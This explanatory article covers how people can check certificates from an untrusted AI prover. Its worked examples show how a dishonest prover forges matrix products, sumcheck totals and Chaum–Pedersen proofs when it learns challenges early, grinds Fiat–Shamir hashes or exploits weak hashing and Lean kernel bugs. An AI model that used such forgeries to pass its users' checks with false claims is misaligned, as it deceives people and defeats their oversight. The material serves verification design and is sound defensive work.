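# Do certificates from an untrusted AI stay sound when it knows the verifier's challenges in advance?

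## What is a certificate, and why do some need a random challenge?

A certificate is evidence supplied with an answer that lets someone check the answer with less effort than it took to find. Researchers in computational complexity theory and cryptography have studied this idea since the 1980s as an exchange between two parties. The prover makes a claim and supplies evidence for it, and the verifier examines the evidence and accepts or rejects the claim. The prover may be dishonest and usually has far more computing power than the verifier.

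People who rely on a capable AI system are in the verifier's position. In *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026) model a large language model as a prover of unlimited ability and its user as a verifier short of time and attention. They ask when the user has good reason to accept an argument they could not have produced. They look for checks on the claim itself, each with a known chance of exposing a falsehood however the model replies. Asking the model to explain itself is not enough, because the explanation may not describe how the model reached its answer.

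Customers who rent computing power from a cloud provider face much the same problem. Woodcock, Andersen and colleagues (2022) survey that field in *State of the Art Report* and require that checking a result take much less effort than computing it. By their account, the check establishes only that the prover ran the computation the verifier specified, not that the verifier specified the right one.

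AI developers already publish answers with certificates attached. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presents results that an internal version of the company's Astra model found. The same model then rewrote each proof in Lean, a language that lets a program check every step.

### Completeness and soundness

Completeness means that a prover who has a true claim and follows the procedure convinces the verifier. Soundness means that, whatever the prover does, the verifier accepts a false claim with at most a small probability, called the soundness error. *Proofs, Arguments, and Zero-Knowledge* (Thaler, 2022), a textbook manuscript, allows a soundness error of up to 1/3 in its formal definition, while *Probabilistic Proof Systems* (Goldreich, 2025) allows 1/2. The exact figure matters little because the verifier can reduce the error by repeating the procedure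 with fresh random choices and rejecting if any run fails. Repeating it k times cuts an error of 1/2 to 1/2^k. Cryptographic applications often require an error below 1/2^128.

This probability is taken only over the verifier's random choices, called its "coins". The bound must hold for each false claim and each prover strategy, not just on average, so the guarantee is very strong as long as the coins are unpredictable. But once the coins are fixed, nothing random remains, and a given false certificate either passes or fails.

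Cryptographers call a system a "proof" only if it is sound against any prover, however powerful. An "argument" is sound only against provers with limited computing power. In an argument system, false claims may have certificates that the verifier would accept, but to find one the prover would have to break some piece of cryptography. The guarantee therefore depends on the assumption that this takes too long.

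A verifier's random choices, or coins, can be private or public. Goldreich gives an example of private coins. The verifier has two systems of equations, and the prover claims that they are different, meaning that no renaming of variables and reordering of equations turns one into the other. The verifier secretly picks one system at random, scrambles its variable names and the order of its equations, and asks the prover which one it picked. If the two systems are the same, the scrambled copy gives no information about which one it came from, so the prover guesses right at most half the time. A prover who could see the verifier's coin would answer correctly every time.

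In a public-coin protocol, the verifier's messages are just its coin tosses, shown openly. Goldwasser and Sipser proved in 1986 that such protocols can replace private-coin ones, with some extra work for the verifier. In Thaler's definition, "public" means that the prover sees each coin toss as soon as the verifier makes it, not beforehand.

The soundness of a public-coin protocol therefore depends on the order of its steps: the prover commits, the verifier challenges, and the prover responds. For example, a probabilistically checkable proof is written redundantly, so that a verifier can read just three bits at random places and still reject a false claim with probability at least 0.49. Sending the whole proof would lose most of the saving. The prover can instead send a commitment, a short message that binds it to every bit of the proof without revealing them all. The verifier's challenge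 then names the places it wants to read, and the prover reveals those bits with evidence that they match the commitment. If the prover saw the challenge before committing, it would need to make only those bits look right.

### Certificates that need no randomness

Many certificates involve no randomness. To show that 8,633 is not prime, a prover can send the factors 89 and 97, and the verifier multiplies them. To show that a system of equations has a solution in whole numbers, the prover sends the solution, and the verifier substitutes it. Finding a solution to a hundred equations in a hundred unknowns may be hopeless, but checking one is still easy. A satisfying assignment for a logical formula works the same way, and so does a Lean proof, though a Lean proof can be very long.

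In these cases, knowing the verifier's steps in advance doesn't help the prover cheat. The verifier performs the same steps every time, so anyone can predict them, yet the soundness error is zero. Interaction is also unnecessary. As Goldreich remarks, a prover who can predict all of the verifier's messages may as well write out the whole exchange and send it.

Two risks remain, neither of which involves prediction. One is a bug in the checker. Lean relies on a small program, the kernel, to check every proof, and in July 2026 its developers fixed two bugs in the kernel within a week. The release notes of Lean (2026) for 22 July describe a bug, which Patrick Hulin found with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol, that let a malicious program make the kernel accept any theorem. The bug did not affect the tool that the developers recommend for checking possibly dishonest proofs.

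The other fault was worse, because it got past that tool as well. According to Lean's postmortem, which skybrian quotes in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, Ramana Kumar used AI assistance to produce an apparently complete "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous question about sequences of whole numbers. The developers pushed a fix an hour after the bug report. An independently written checker did not share the flaw, but Lean says it had an unrelated one, since repaired, and Kumar showed that a single file could exploit both. A second checker therefore helps less against a prover who looks for bugs than against accidents.

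The more common danger is a wrongly stated claim. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* recommends Lean because checking prose proofs takes so much labour, provided the problem statement is right. Tao (2026), in *A small cautionary tale with autoformalization*, reports a case where it was wrong. The proving system AlphaProof very quickly proved the Lean version of an inequality needed for a number theory project, and only afterwards did someone notice that this version meant something else. Lean had treated the exponent 3/2 as whole-number division, which rounds down to 1, so n^(3/2) had become n. The proof was valid, but it proved the wrong statement. Tao blamed his own hasty review of a formalisation that another AI tool had drafted.

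These certificates also work for only a limited set of claims. A solution shows that a system of equations is solvable, but most researchers believe that no comparably short, mechanically checkable certificate exists in general for the claim that a system has no solution. Interactive proofs with random challenges do exist for such claims, and Goldreich counts this among the striking facts of the field. Randomness therefore lets a prover establish more claims. It also often greatly reduces the computation needed to check claims that a verifier could check without it.

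### Spot checks and Freivalds' test

The simplest use of randomness is to check part of something and infer something about the whole. Zhang and colleagues describe an organiser who wants to know whether a conference schedule is free of conflicts. If the schedule has to meet J requirements and violates at least one, checking a single requirement chosen at random finds a violation with probability at least 1/J.

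That guarantee is valid but weak. If one of 200 requirements is violated, the organiser would need about 1,380 independent random draws to bring the chance of missing it below 1/1024, and could have checked all 200 in a fraction of the time. Spot checks save time when an error anywhere in the answer shows up in a large share of the possible questions. Probabilistically checkable proofs ensure this by adding redundancy. For the multiplication of matrices (square tables of numbers), a test that Rūsiņš Freivalds published in 1977 needs only the answer itself.

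The prover supplies a matrix C and claims it is the product of two n-by-n matrices, A and B. Recomputing AB by the schoolbook method takes about n³ multiplications. Freivalds' verifier instead draws a random vector r with n entries, each 0 or 1 with equal probability. It computes Br, multiplies the result by A, and checks whether the answer equals Cr. These three matrix-vector products take about 3n² multiplications in total. For n = 10,000, that is 300 million multiplications instead of a trillion.

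If C is right, the two sides agree for every r. If C is wrong, the difference D = AB − C has a nonzero entry d in column j of some row. Chen (2026), in *Deterministic Verification and Computation of Real Matrix Products*, gives a short argument that the test then catches the error at least half the time. Suppose every bit of r except the j-th is fixed. Switching the j-th bit from 0 to 1 changes that row's entry of Dr by d, so the entry cannot be zero in both cases. At least one of the two settings therefore exposes the error, and the verifier picks each with probability 1/2.

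Chen's smallest example shows how the verifier can miss an error. Let A and B both be the 2-by-2 identity matrix, with rows (1, 0) and (0, 1), so their product is also the identity. The prover claims that the product is C, with rows (0, 1) and (0, 1). For r = (1, 1), the true product and C both give (1, 1), and the verifier accepts. For r = (1, 0), the true product gives (1, 0) while C gives (0, 0), and the verifier rejects. The verifier misses the error for two of the four possible vectors, (0, 0) and (1, 1), and catches it for the other two.

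One test therefore misses an error with probability at most 1/2, and ten independent tests all miss it with probability at most 1/1024. At n = 10,000, ten tests still take over 300 times fewer steps than recomputing the product by the schoolbook method. If all the arithmetic takes place in a finite field F, such as the whole numbers modulo a prime, and the verifier draws the entries of r from all of F, a single test misses an error with probability at most one over the size of F. *Maverick* (2026), a scheme for checking the computations of language models, uses this version. It also notes that the test saves no work for a matrix times a single vector, because it takes as many steps as the multiplication itself.

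Bennett, Gajulapalli and colleagues (2023), in *Matrix Multiplication Verification Using Coding Theory*, describe checking matrix products quickly without random coins as a key goal of research on removing randomness from algorithms. Künnemann (2018), in *On Nondeterministic Derandomization of Freivalds' Algorithm*, partly achieved this with a deterministic test for whole-number matrices. The test takes only slightly more than n² steps and detects any error affecting at most n entries, but a dishonest prover can get more than n entries wrong.

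In November 2026, Chen proved that the answer is no for real numbers, using a proof whose core was developed by generative AI. A deterministic verifier who receives only A, B and C, and must be right on every input, needs a number of steps that grows with the same exponent as multiplication itself. The theorem holds whatever the value of that exponent. Chen illustrates the gap by assuming an exponent of 9/4 and the accompanying lower bound, both from an OpenAI preprint of the same month, and so compares n^2.25 with n². This gap widens slowly, reaching a factor of ten at n = 10,000 if constants are ignored. Most of the practical saving arises because everyday multiplication takes many more steps than the theoretical minimum. Chen's theorem does not cover arithmetic modulo a fixed prime. It also leaves open Künnemann's further question of whether a prover who sent extra evidence along with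 C could bring a deterministic verifier down to about n² steps.

### The case for a single message

Interactive proofs are inconvenient because the prover has to be present whenever someone wants to check, and only the person who asked the questions has good reason to be convinced. Thaler illustrates the second problem with a prover, Peggy, and a verifier, Victor. If Peggy gives Victor an ordinary written proof, he can copy it for Tammy, who will be as convinced as he was. If Peggy answers Victor's random questions, a transcript need not convince Tammy, because she has to trust Victor that Peggy didn't know the questions in advance.

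A non-interactive certificate is a single message that anyone can check, so it avoids both problems. An auditor can store it and check it years later, when the model that produced it may no longer be running. A company can forward it to a regulator, and many people can check it without coordinating or trusting one another.

Freivalds' test shows that a certificate can have these advantages even when checking it relies on randomness. The certificate is just C, and each reader can draw a private random vector after receiving it. This works only because the verifier needs nothing further from the prover. Complexity theorists widely believe that any claim that can be certified this way also has a certificate that a deterministic verifier can check, perhaps more slowly, and so that randomness without interaction can speed up checking but doesn't allow new kinds of claim to be certified. Interactive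 proofs are much more powerful because the prover must answer the verifier's questions.

To pack such an exchange into one message, the prover must answer every challenge before it sends the certificate, so it has to know all the challenges in advance. They may be constants in the verifier's software or a string published for general use. Under the Fiat–Shamir transform, the prover computes them by hashing its own earlier messages.

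## What can a prover do if it learns the challenge early?

### Forging a matrix product

A prover who knows the vector r before it sends C can pass Freivalds' test with a false product every time. Let A have rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and let B have rows (0, 1) and (1, 1). Their true product has rows (2, 3) and (4, 7). Suppose the prover knows the verifier will use r = (1, 1). The verifier will compute Br = (1, 2), then A(Br) = (5, 11), and compare the result with Cr. Multiplying a matrix by (1, 1) adds up each row, so any C whose rows add up to 5 and 11 will pass.

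The prover can therefore swap two entries and send C with rows (3, 2) and (4, 7). It could also send rows (1000, −995) and (4, 7). It doesn't need to know the true product, because it can compute A(Br) with as little work as the verifier and then fill in a matrix C for which Cr equals the result.

If the verifier draws r from the four possible vectors after C arrives, it catches the swapped matrix half the time. The vectors (0, 0) and (1, 1) miss the error. For r = (1, 0), the true product gives (2, 4) and C gives (3, 4). For r = (0, 1), the true product gives (3, 7) and C gives (2, 7).

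Repeating the test helps much less when the prover knows the vectors. Ten known vectors impose only ten linear conditions on each row of C. If n = 10,000, the prover can choose at least 9,990 entries of every row freely and solve for the rest.

### Testing a polynomial at one point

Many proof systems work with polynomials instead of matrices because two different polynomials rarely agree. As Thaler explains, two different polynomials of degree at most d over a field F agree on at most d points, because their difference is nonzero and has degree at most d, so it has at most d roots. If a prover sends a false polynomial and the verifier can evaluate the true one, the verifier can compare the two at a random point and will miss the error with probability at most d/|F|, where |F| is the number of elements in F.

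The verifier loses this protection if the prover knows the point in advance. Suppose all arithmetic is modulo 11, the true polynomial is x² + x + 2, and the verifier always checks x = 5. The prover can add x − 5, which is zero at x = 5, and send x² + 2x − 3. Both polynomials equal 32 at x = 5, which is 10 modulo 11, but they differ at the other ten points. Checking a random point would therefore expose this forgery with probability 10/11.

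The same trick works for any d known points, because the prover can add a polynomial that is zero at all of them. Checking d + 1 points would rule out forgery, since that many values determine a polynomial of degree d. But such a polynomial has d + 1 coefficients, so the verifier could compare those directly instead.

Thaler uses the polynomial test to compare Alice's file with Bob's. Alice treats the n characters of her file as the coefficients of a polynomial, picks a random point r, and sends Bob r and the polynomial's value there. Bob evaluates his own file's polynomial at r and checks whether the values match. If they work modulo a prime of at least n², Bob misses a difference with probability below 1/n. For files of a million characters, Alice needs to send only two numbers of about 40 bits each, whereas no deterministic method can do better than sending the whole file. But someone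 who knew r beforehand could prepare a different file with the same value at r.

Thaler also turns Freivalds' test into a polynomial test by choosing the vector (1, r, r², …, rⁿ⁻¹) for a random field element r. Multiplying a row of C by this vector evaluates, at r, the polynomial whose coefficients are that row's entries. The verifier needs one random number instead of n, and misses an error with probability at most (n − 1)/|F|.

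### How the sumcheck protocol chains these tests

Lund, Fortnow, Karloff and Nisan introduced the sumcheck protocol, which uses a series of polynomial tests to check a long sum. The prover claims to know the total of a polynomial g over every way of setting its variables to 0 or 1. With 30 variables, the sum has more than a billion terms, but the verifier can check it with 30 short rounds and a single evaluation of g.

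Each round deals with one variable and follows the steps listed in Katz's lecture slides, *ZK Proofs*. The prover sends a polynomial in that variable alone, which should equal the sum of g over all the variables still to come. The verifier checks the polynomial's degree and checks that its values at 0 and 1 add up to the current total. The verifier draws a random challenge only after these checks, and the polynomial's value at the challenge becomes the total for the next round. After the last round, the verifier evaluates g at the point formed by all the challenges and compares the result with the final total.

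A small example shows how a prover that knows only the first challenge in advance can get a false total accepted. Let g(x, y) = 1 + 2x + xy, with arithmetic modulo 101. Its values when x and y are each 0 or 1 are 1, 1, 3 and 4, so the true total is 9, and an honest prover opens with the polynomial 5x + 2. A dishonest prover claims that the total is 14. It must send a polynomial whose values at 0 and 1 add up to 14, which rules out the honest one. If it knows that the first challenge will be 3, it can send 4x + 5, whose values at 0 and 1 are 5 and 9, so the verifier's check passes. At x = 3, both polynomials equal 17, so the next round starts from a correct total. The prover can then follow the protocol honestly and will pass whatever the second challenge is.

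Without that knowledge, the prover would have only a 1 in 101 chance of escaping detection through the first challenge, because 4x + 5 and 5x + 2 agree only at x = 3. If the first challenge weren't 3, the second would give the prover another 1 in 101 chance.

A cheating prover normally needs to know only one challenge in advance, from any round, because it can carry the false total forward until it reaches that challenge. *The Sum-Check Protocol*, a chapter of an online book, mistakenly states that the prover would have to predict all of them. The chapter is right that the verifier must fix the degree limits beforehand. Without a limit, a prover could send a polynomial that differs from the honest one only at 0, and almost no random challenge would reveal the difference.

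When the challenges are unpredictable, the soundness error is at most the sum of the degree limits divided by |F|. *Soundness of the GKR Protocol for Sparse-Merkle Updates, with a Machine-Checked Core* (Kim, 2026) applies this bound to a system based on the GKR protocol, which runs one sumcheck for each layer of a computation. The system computes in a field of about 2³¹ elements but draws its challenges from a larger field of about 2¹²⁴. For a single sumcheck with 20 variables and a degree limit of 4 in each, the larger field reduces the error from about 4 in 100 million to less than 1 in 10³⁵, but it doesn't help against a prover who already knows a challenge.

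### When the leak happens

Kim explains that such bounds assume the claim and the prover's strategy are fixed before the verifier draws the challenges. If the prover learns a challenge earlier, the consequences depend on what it has left to decide.

**A prover that learns the challenge before choosing its claim** can pick a false claim to suit the challenge, as in the matrix forgery. This works even when the user supplies A and B, because the claim is AB = C and the prover chooses C. Cryptographers call soundness "adaptive" if it holds even when the prover picks its claim after seeing the public parameters. Non-adaptive soundness covers only claims fixed beforehand.

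If the prover learns the challenge **after making its claim but before committing**, it can no longer change the claim, but it can tailor its evidence to the challenge. In the sumcheck example, the prover had already claimed a total of 14 and used the leaked challenge to choose the polynomial 4x + 5. It could have defended any other false total in the same way.

Leaking the challenge after the prover has committed to its answer does no harm if the prover's reply cannot affect the result of the check. In the conference example of Zhang and colleagues, the organiser draws a requirement to check only once the schedule is finished. If the draw concerns a speaker whose two sessions overlap, the check fails whatever the language model replies, because the organiser compares the reply with the original records. The organiser could therefore announce the draw as soon as the schedule is final. Announcing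 it before the model wrote the schedule would let the model satisfy that requirement and violate another.

A leak after the prover has committed is harmless, because the prover can no longer change the message that the challenge tests. This is why public-coin protocols can reveal their coins. In a protocol with several rounds, the same condition applies to each challenge separately. In sumcheck, for example, the verifier can reveal the first challenge once the first polynomial has arrived, but the second must remain unpredictable until the next polynomial arrives. The verifier may also draw all its coins at the start if it keeps each one secret until its turn. Reusing a secret challenge for later certificates is riskier, because the prover may learn something about it from which certificates the verifier accepts.

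### One public string for every claim

Publishing the verifier's coins in advance can still be safe in a protocol where the coins come first and the prover then sends its whole certificate. The usual soundness bound for such a protocol holds even if the prover sees the coins before writing the certificate, as long as the claim was fixed before the prover saw them. Publishing the coins early therefore only adds the freedom to choose the claim after seeing them.

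The union bound limits how much a prover can gain by choosing its claim after seeing the challenge. Suppose that claims are n bits long and that, for any one false claim, the probability that a random challenge lets some certificate pass is at most ε. Since there are at most 2ⁿ false claims, the probability that the challenge lets at least one of them pass is at most 2ⁿ × ε.

That bound is usually useless for a single run because 2ⁿ is enormous. Repeating the protocol k times with independent strings, and requiring the prover to pass every time, replaces ε with εᵏ. For claims of 1,000 bits and an error of 1/2, 1,040 repetitions reduce the bound to 2⁻⁴⁰, or about one in a trillion. With fresh coins for each claim, 40 repetitions would give the same assurance about that claim. Fixing the string in advance therefore takes 26 times as much work per claim, but lets the verifier use one string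 for all claims.

If the string is good, no false claim can pass, so even a prover with unlimited computing power and years to study the string could not find one. A fixed hash function doesn't offer this guarantee. It condenses long inputs into short outputs, so some pairs of inputs must share an output, and Thaler points out that an adversary with unlimited preparation could have such a pair ready. He therefore argues that cryptographers should model even a standard hash function as a random draw from a large family, with the adversary's preparation ending before the draw.

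The union bound argument requires the string to be truly random, because it shows that good strings are plentiful but gives no quick way to recognise one. If the prover can influence the choice, it may be able to make a bad string more likely.

The string must also have more than n bits for the union bound to fall below 1. If even one possible string lets a false claim pass, that claim's error is at least one divided by the number of strings. The argument therefore cannot justify using a 256-bit seed for 1,000-bit claims.

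The most important condition is that the coins come first in the original protocol. Sumcheck fails this condition because each challenge must come after the polynomial it tests. If the verifier published all the challenges at the start, a prover could defend false totals for almost any choice of challenges, and repeating the protocol would not help.

The verifier only needs to count the claims that the prover can choose among. If a user chooses a yes-or-no question independently of the string, there is only one false answer, so the error for that question is still at most ε without extra repetitions. If the prover can influence the question, the verifier has to count every question the prover might steer the user towards.

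### What fixed vectors cost in Freivalds' test

Freivalds' test meets the condition that the coins come first, since the prover sends nothing after C. If the arithmetic is over a field and the entries can take any value, a fixed list of vectors misses some error exactly when some nonzero row has a zero product with every vector on the list. Such a row exists unless the vectors span the whole space, so catching every error takes n linearly independent vectors. In the 2-by-2 example, (1, 1) alone misses some errors, but (1, 1) and (1, 0) together catch them all.

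Each vector requires about 3n² multiplications, so n vectors require about 3n³. Checking the product would therefore take the verifier three times as long as computing it by the schoolbook method.

Bundling the n vectors into a matrix lets the verifier use faster multiplication methods, but the check then takes at least as long as a fast multiplication. *Matrix Multiplication Verification Using Coding Theory* extends this result to a wider class of deterministic tests, which multiply the error matrix AB − C by fixed matrices on either side and check that the result is zero. The error matrix has n² unknown entries, so the tests must supply at least n² linear equations. If the verifier computes each test separately, this takes at least as long as multiplying A and B. Chen also uses the theorem on deterministic checks over the real numbers to derive a gap between randomised and deterministic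 tests of whether a polynomial is zero everywhere. For a certain kind of polynomial specified by about S coefficients, a randomised test takes about S steps, while any deterministic test takes at least about S^(9/8) steps if the matrix multiplication exponent is 9/4.

For whole numbers of limited size, a single fixed vector can detect every error. Korec and Wiedermann use (1, α, α², …, αⁿ⁻¹), with α so large that no error within the size limit can cancel out. Multiplying by this vector packs each row into one long number. In the 2-by-2 example, α = 100 gives (302, 704) for the true product and (203, 704) for the forgery with its first row swapped. To cheat, the prover would need an entry above the limit, such as a first row of (102, 2), which also gives 302. The number of multiplications is still about n², but the powers of α grow to at least about n digits, so the work rises to about n³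 operations on single digits.

The prover can know every possible challenge in advance, as long as it cannot predict which one the verifier will pick after C arrives. Kimbrel and Sinha's version of the test uses the same kind of vector, with α drawn from the numbers 1 to 2n and arithmetic modulo a suitable prime. Each nonzero row of the error matrix gives a polynomial in α with at most n − 1 roots, so a false C passes for fewer than half of the 2n vectors. For n = 10,000, the verifier needs only about 15 random bits to pick one of the 20,000 vectors, compared with 10,000 bits for Freivalds' original test.

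## Can a hash of the conversation replace fresh randomness?

A prover that writes both sides of the exchange must not be able to learn a challenge before it has written the message being tested. In 1986 Amos Fiat and Adi Shamir proposed generating the challenges with a hash function, a fixed procedure that turns a message of any length into a short string of bits that looks random. A small change to the message gives an unrelated string. Under the Fiat–Shamir transform, the prover obtains each challenge by hashing what it has already written, so it must choose a message before it can learn the challenge that tests that message.

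### Three messages become one

A protocol by David Chaum and Torben Pedersen shows how this works. The claim is that, for four public numbers G, H, X and Y, a single secret exponent x gives both X = Gˣ and Y = Hˣ. Real systems use enormous numbers, but arithmetic modulo 23 is enough for an example. Let G = 2 and H = 3. The claim is true for X = 9 and Y = 13, because 2⁵ = 9 and 3⁵ = 13 modulo 23. It is false for X = 9 and Y = 16, because 9 is 2⁵ but 16 is 3⁶.

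The conversation has three messages:

1. The prover picks a random number a and sends the commitments A = Gᵃ and B = Hᵃ.
2. The verifier sends a random challenge c from 0 to 10.
3. The prover replies with z = a + cx, modulo 11. (Exponents wrap around at 11 because 2¹¹ and 3¹¹ both equal 1 modulo 23.)

The verifier accepts if Gᶻ = A × Xᶜ and Hᶻ = B × Yᶜ. For the true claim, with a = 4 and c = 3, the prover sends A = 16 and B = 12 and then replies with z = 8. Both checks pass because 2⁸ and 16 × 9³ both equal 3, while 3⁸ and 12 × 13³ both equal 6.

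A prover defending the false claim can use a different exponent for each commitment, A = 2ᵃ and B = 3ᵇ. The first check then requires z = a + 5c and the second requires z = b + 6c, and these agree only if c = a − b. The prover can therefore answer only one of the eleven challenges for any pair of commitments. If it knew in advance that the challenge would be 3, it could send A = 16 and B = 3, reply with 8, and pass.

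Instead of receiving the challenge c from the verifier, the prover computes it by hashing the list G, H, X, Y, A, B. It then computes z as before and sends A, B and z as the certificate. The verifier hashes the same list to get c and makes the same two checks.

When a protocol has several rounds, the prover computes each challenge by hashing the claim and all the messages it has sent so far. In sumcheck, for example, those messages are polynomials.

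### Why the prover can't steer a random oracle

Cryptographers usually analyse the transform in the random oracle model, which idealises the hash function as a truly random function that everyone can query. Because its value at each new input is an independent random draw, the prover can't use earlier hashes to predict the next one, or work backwards from a convenient challenge to a commitment that produces it. It can compute the challenge for any message, but if that challenge is unfavourable, it can only change the message and hash again.

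A verifier asks once and holds the prover to its answer, but a cheating prover can retry with a random function. A 2023 lecture on MIT OpenCourseWare gives the intuition that it shouldn't matter which of the two the prover talks to. However, the lecture's example is a protocol with a soundness error of 1/2, so a cheating prover who can retry needs only two attempts on average to succeed.

If a three-message protocol has soundness error ε when run live, each hash gives the prover at most a probability ε of drawing a challenge it can answer. After Q hashes, the chance that any attempt has worked is at most about Q × ε. This holds even if the prover tries a different false claim each time, because it must compute a new hash to see the challenge for each claim, whereas a single published string serves as the challenge for all 2ⁿ claims.

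The result is an argument, not a proof, because a prover with unlimited computing power could keep hashing until it succeeded.

Real hash functions are short public programs, so the guarantee does not strictly apply to them. According to Chen, Lombardi and colleagues, in *Does Fiat-Shamir Require a Cryptographic Hash Function?*, soundness with a real hash usually rests on the heuristic assumption that if a certificate is sound with a random oracle, it will also be sound with a sufficiently unstructured hash function such as SHA-2. But cryptographers have built some protocols that are sound with a random oracle and unsound with every actual hash function.

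### How much grinding costs

Grinding means trying many first messages offline until the hash gives a convenient challenge. It changes what counts as a small error. An error of 2⁻⁴⁰, or about one in a trillion, is small enough in a live conversation, because the verifier sees every failed attempt and can stop answering. Even if the verifier allowed one attempt per second, a cheating AI would need about 35,000 years on average to succeed.

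When the challenges come from a hash, a cheating prover can retry offline without the verifier seeing its failed attempts. A single graphics card can compute a trillion standard hashes, or about 2⁴⁰, in minutes. If the error is 2⁻⁴⁰, a prover that makes 2⁴⁰ attempts succeeds with probability 63%. If the error is 2⁻¹²⁸, the same effort succeeds with probability 2⁻⁸⁸, and even 2⁸⁰ hashes succeed with probability only 2⁻⁴⁸. The verifier therefore has to set the error low enough to withstand all the computation the prover can do, including any done before it sends anything. Nguyen, Ho and Biryukov's survey of the transform's failures lists brute force among those with a known practical exploit.

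A quantum computer would make grinding faster. For three-message protocols, cryptographers have proved that Q quantum attempts multiply the error by at most about Q², instead of Q, so a protocol with an error of 2⁻¹²⁸ would withstand up to roughly 2⁶⁴ attempts.

### Winning one round at a time

Protocols with many rounds can lose far more than a factor of Q. Suppose a protocol has 128 sequential rounds, and in each one a cheating prover has a 1/2 chance of drawing a challenge it can answer. In a live conversation, it must draw such a challenge in every round to get a false claim accepted, so the error is 2⁻¹²⁸.

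After the transform, the prover can work through the rounds one at a time. It varies its first message until the hash gives a challenge it can answer, which takes two attempts on average. It then keeps that message and does the same with the second. Each challenge depends on all the earlier messages, but this doesn't help the verifier, because the prover never has to change them. The whole forgery takes about 256 hashes.

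The designer can avoid this by running the 128 repetitions side by side. If each repetition has only three messages, the prover puts all 128 commitments into one hash and gets all 128 challenges together. A cheating prover needs every challenge to be convenient at once, which takes about 2¹²⁸ attempts.

The small sumcheck example from the previous section, with arithmetic modulo 101, fails in the same way. To defend the false total of 14, the prover can choose among 100 first polynomials that each agree with the honest one at a single point. If it hashes all of them, there is a 63% chance that at least one produces a challenge at its point of agreement. If none does, the prover can try about a hundred second polynomials for each failed first one, which makes success virtually certain. Real systems prevent this by drawing challenges from a much larger field.

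Soundness against state restoration rules out such attacks. Its definition lets the prover in the live protocol, at any point, return the verifier to an earlier stage of the conversation, send a different message, and receive a fresh random challenge. The prover wins if any of the resulting conversations ends with the verifier accepting a false claim. A protocol is sound in this sense if the prover's chance of winning remains tiny even after a very large number of restarts.

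Hashing a new message gives the prover a new challenge, just as restarting the verifier from an earlier round would. A protocol that stays sound against a prover who can restart the verifier this way therefore also stays sound after the transform, in the random oracle model. The protocol with 128 rounds of coin tosses does not, because a cheating prover can retry each round until it wins, using about 256 messages in total.

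For protocols in general, the proven bound is poor. Replacing μ random challenges with hashes may multiply the error by about Q^μ, where Q is the number of hashes the prover computes. With 20 challenges and 2⁴⁰ hashes, that factor is around 2⁸⁰⁰, so the bound is useless unless the designer makes the original error smaller than about 2⁻⁸⁰⁰.

Many practical protocols do much better. The Chaum–Pedersen protocol is "special-sound", which means that anyone can compute the secret exponent from correct replies to two different challenges for the same commitments. In the example above, the reply to challenge 3 was 8, and the reply to 5 would have been 7. Dividing the difference between the replies by the difference between the challenges, modulo 11, gives (8 − 7)/(3 − 5) = 5, which is x. So a prover that could answer two challenges must have a valid x, and the claim must be true. The definition extends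 to longer protocols, where a suitable tree of accepted conversations yields the secret. Cryptographers have proved that for all special-sound protocols, the transform multiplies the error by at most Q + 1, regardless of the number of rounds.

Repetition can also break this bound. Suppose a special-sound protocol has two challenges, and each gives a cheating prover a 2⁻²⁰ chance of escaping detection. Escaping at either challenge is enough. Running four copies side by side reduces the live error to about 2⁻⁷⁶, because the prover has to escape in all four. Offline, the prover can vary its first message until two of the four copies have escaped, which takes about 180 billion hashes. It can then vary its second message until the other two escape, which takes about 1.1 trillion. The total is about 1.3 trillion hashes, far fewer than the 2⁷⁶ (more than 10²²) that the live error would suggest.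 Some lattice-based proof systems, which are meant to resist quantum computers, use this kind of repetition.

### What happens when the hash leaves something out

So far, the hash has covered the claim and all the prover's messages, which cryptographers call the strong Fiat–Shamir transform. The weak version hashes only the messages. It can still be sound if someone else fixed the claim beforehand, but it loses adaptive soundness, because a prover that chooses its own claim can do so after learning the challenges.

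In the Chaum–Pedersen example, suppose the challenge is a hash of A and B alone. The prover picks A = 16, B = 3 and z = 8, and finds that the hash is 3. It then solves the two checks for X and Y. Working modulo 11, the first check gives X the exponent (8 − 4)/3 = 5 and the second gives Y the exponent (8 − 1)/3 = 6, so X = 9 and Y = 16. This is the false claim from before, and its certificate passes. Any other nonzero hash would also have led to a false claim, so the prover doesn't need to grind. Orrù and Yun (2026), in *Fiat-Shamir Transformation*, use this forgery to explain why the hash input must include the claim.

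It comes from an analysis of Helios, an online voting system. Helios combines encrypted votes into an encrypted total and decrypts only the total. *Secrecy and Verifiability* (Keeler and Smyth, 2026) explains that the private key in this type of encryption is an exponent. Raising a fixed base to that exponent gives the public key, and decryption raises part of the encrypted total to the same exponent. Proving that the two exponents match therefore proves honest decryption. In 2012 David Bernhard, Olivier Pereira and Bogdan Warinschi showed that Helios hashed only the commitments. Under plausible conditions, malicious participants could make the count run forever or change the result. Hashing the claim as well fixed the flaw.

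The same mistake appeared in newer systems a decade later. In April 2022 the security firm Trail of Bits disclosed bugs it named Frozen Heart in software for proof systems including Bulletproofs and Plonk. The original Bulletproofs paper had left some of the public values out of the hash, and programmers followed the paper. The fix was again to add the missing values to the hash.

In *Weak Fiat-Shamir Attacks on Modern Proof Systems* (2024), Dao, Grubbs and colleagues surveyed more than 75 implementations and found 36 vulnerabilities of this type across 12 proof systems. Some let the prover choose nearly everything about its false claim. In Plonk, for example, the verifier's equation includes a weighted sum of the public inputs, whose weights depend on the challenge. If the challenge doesn't depend on the inputs, the prover can set all but one of them to any values and solve for the last.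 In two blockchain protocols, such forgeries would have let an attacker create unlimited currency. Dao and colleagues also released a tool, Decree, to help programmers avoid the mistake.

#### Six systems in 2025 and 2026

The same class of bug persisted after the warnings. *Unfaithful Claims* (2026), by the security firm OtterSec, describes it in six systems, most of them built to certify that a program ran correctly on given inputs. To show how serious the bug was, OtterSec invited readers to get two of the systems to certify a counterexample to Fermat's Last Theorem.

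The bug in Jolt, the first of the six, involved sumcheck. To save space, provers often leave one coefficient out of each polynomial, and the verifier works it out from the claimed total. In the small example, an honest prover would send only the constant term of its first polynomial, which is 2. Suppose the prover sends 5 instead, and the hash, which doesn't cover the claimed total S, gives the challenge 3. The verifier works out that the other coefficient is S − 10, so the polynomial's value at 3 is 5 + 3(S − 10), or 3S − 25. The honest polynomial's value there is 17. The prover solves 3S − 25 = 17, announces a total of 14, and continues honestly. This is the forgery from the previous section, except that the prover doesn't have to foresee the challenge, because it can choose the false total after seeing it.

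The other five systems left out different values, and some forgeries needed harder algebra:

| System | What the hash left out | What a forger had to solve | Fixed |
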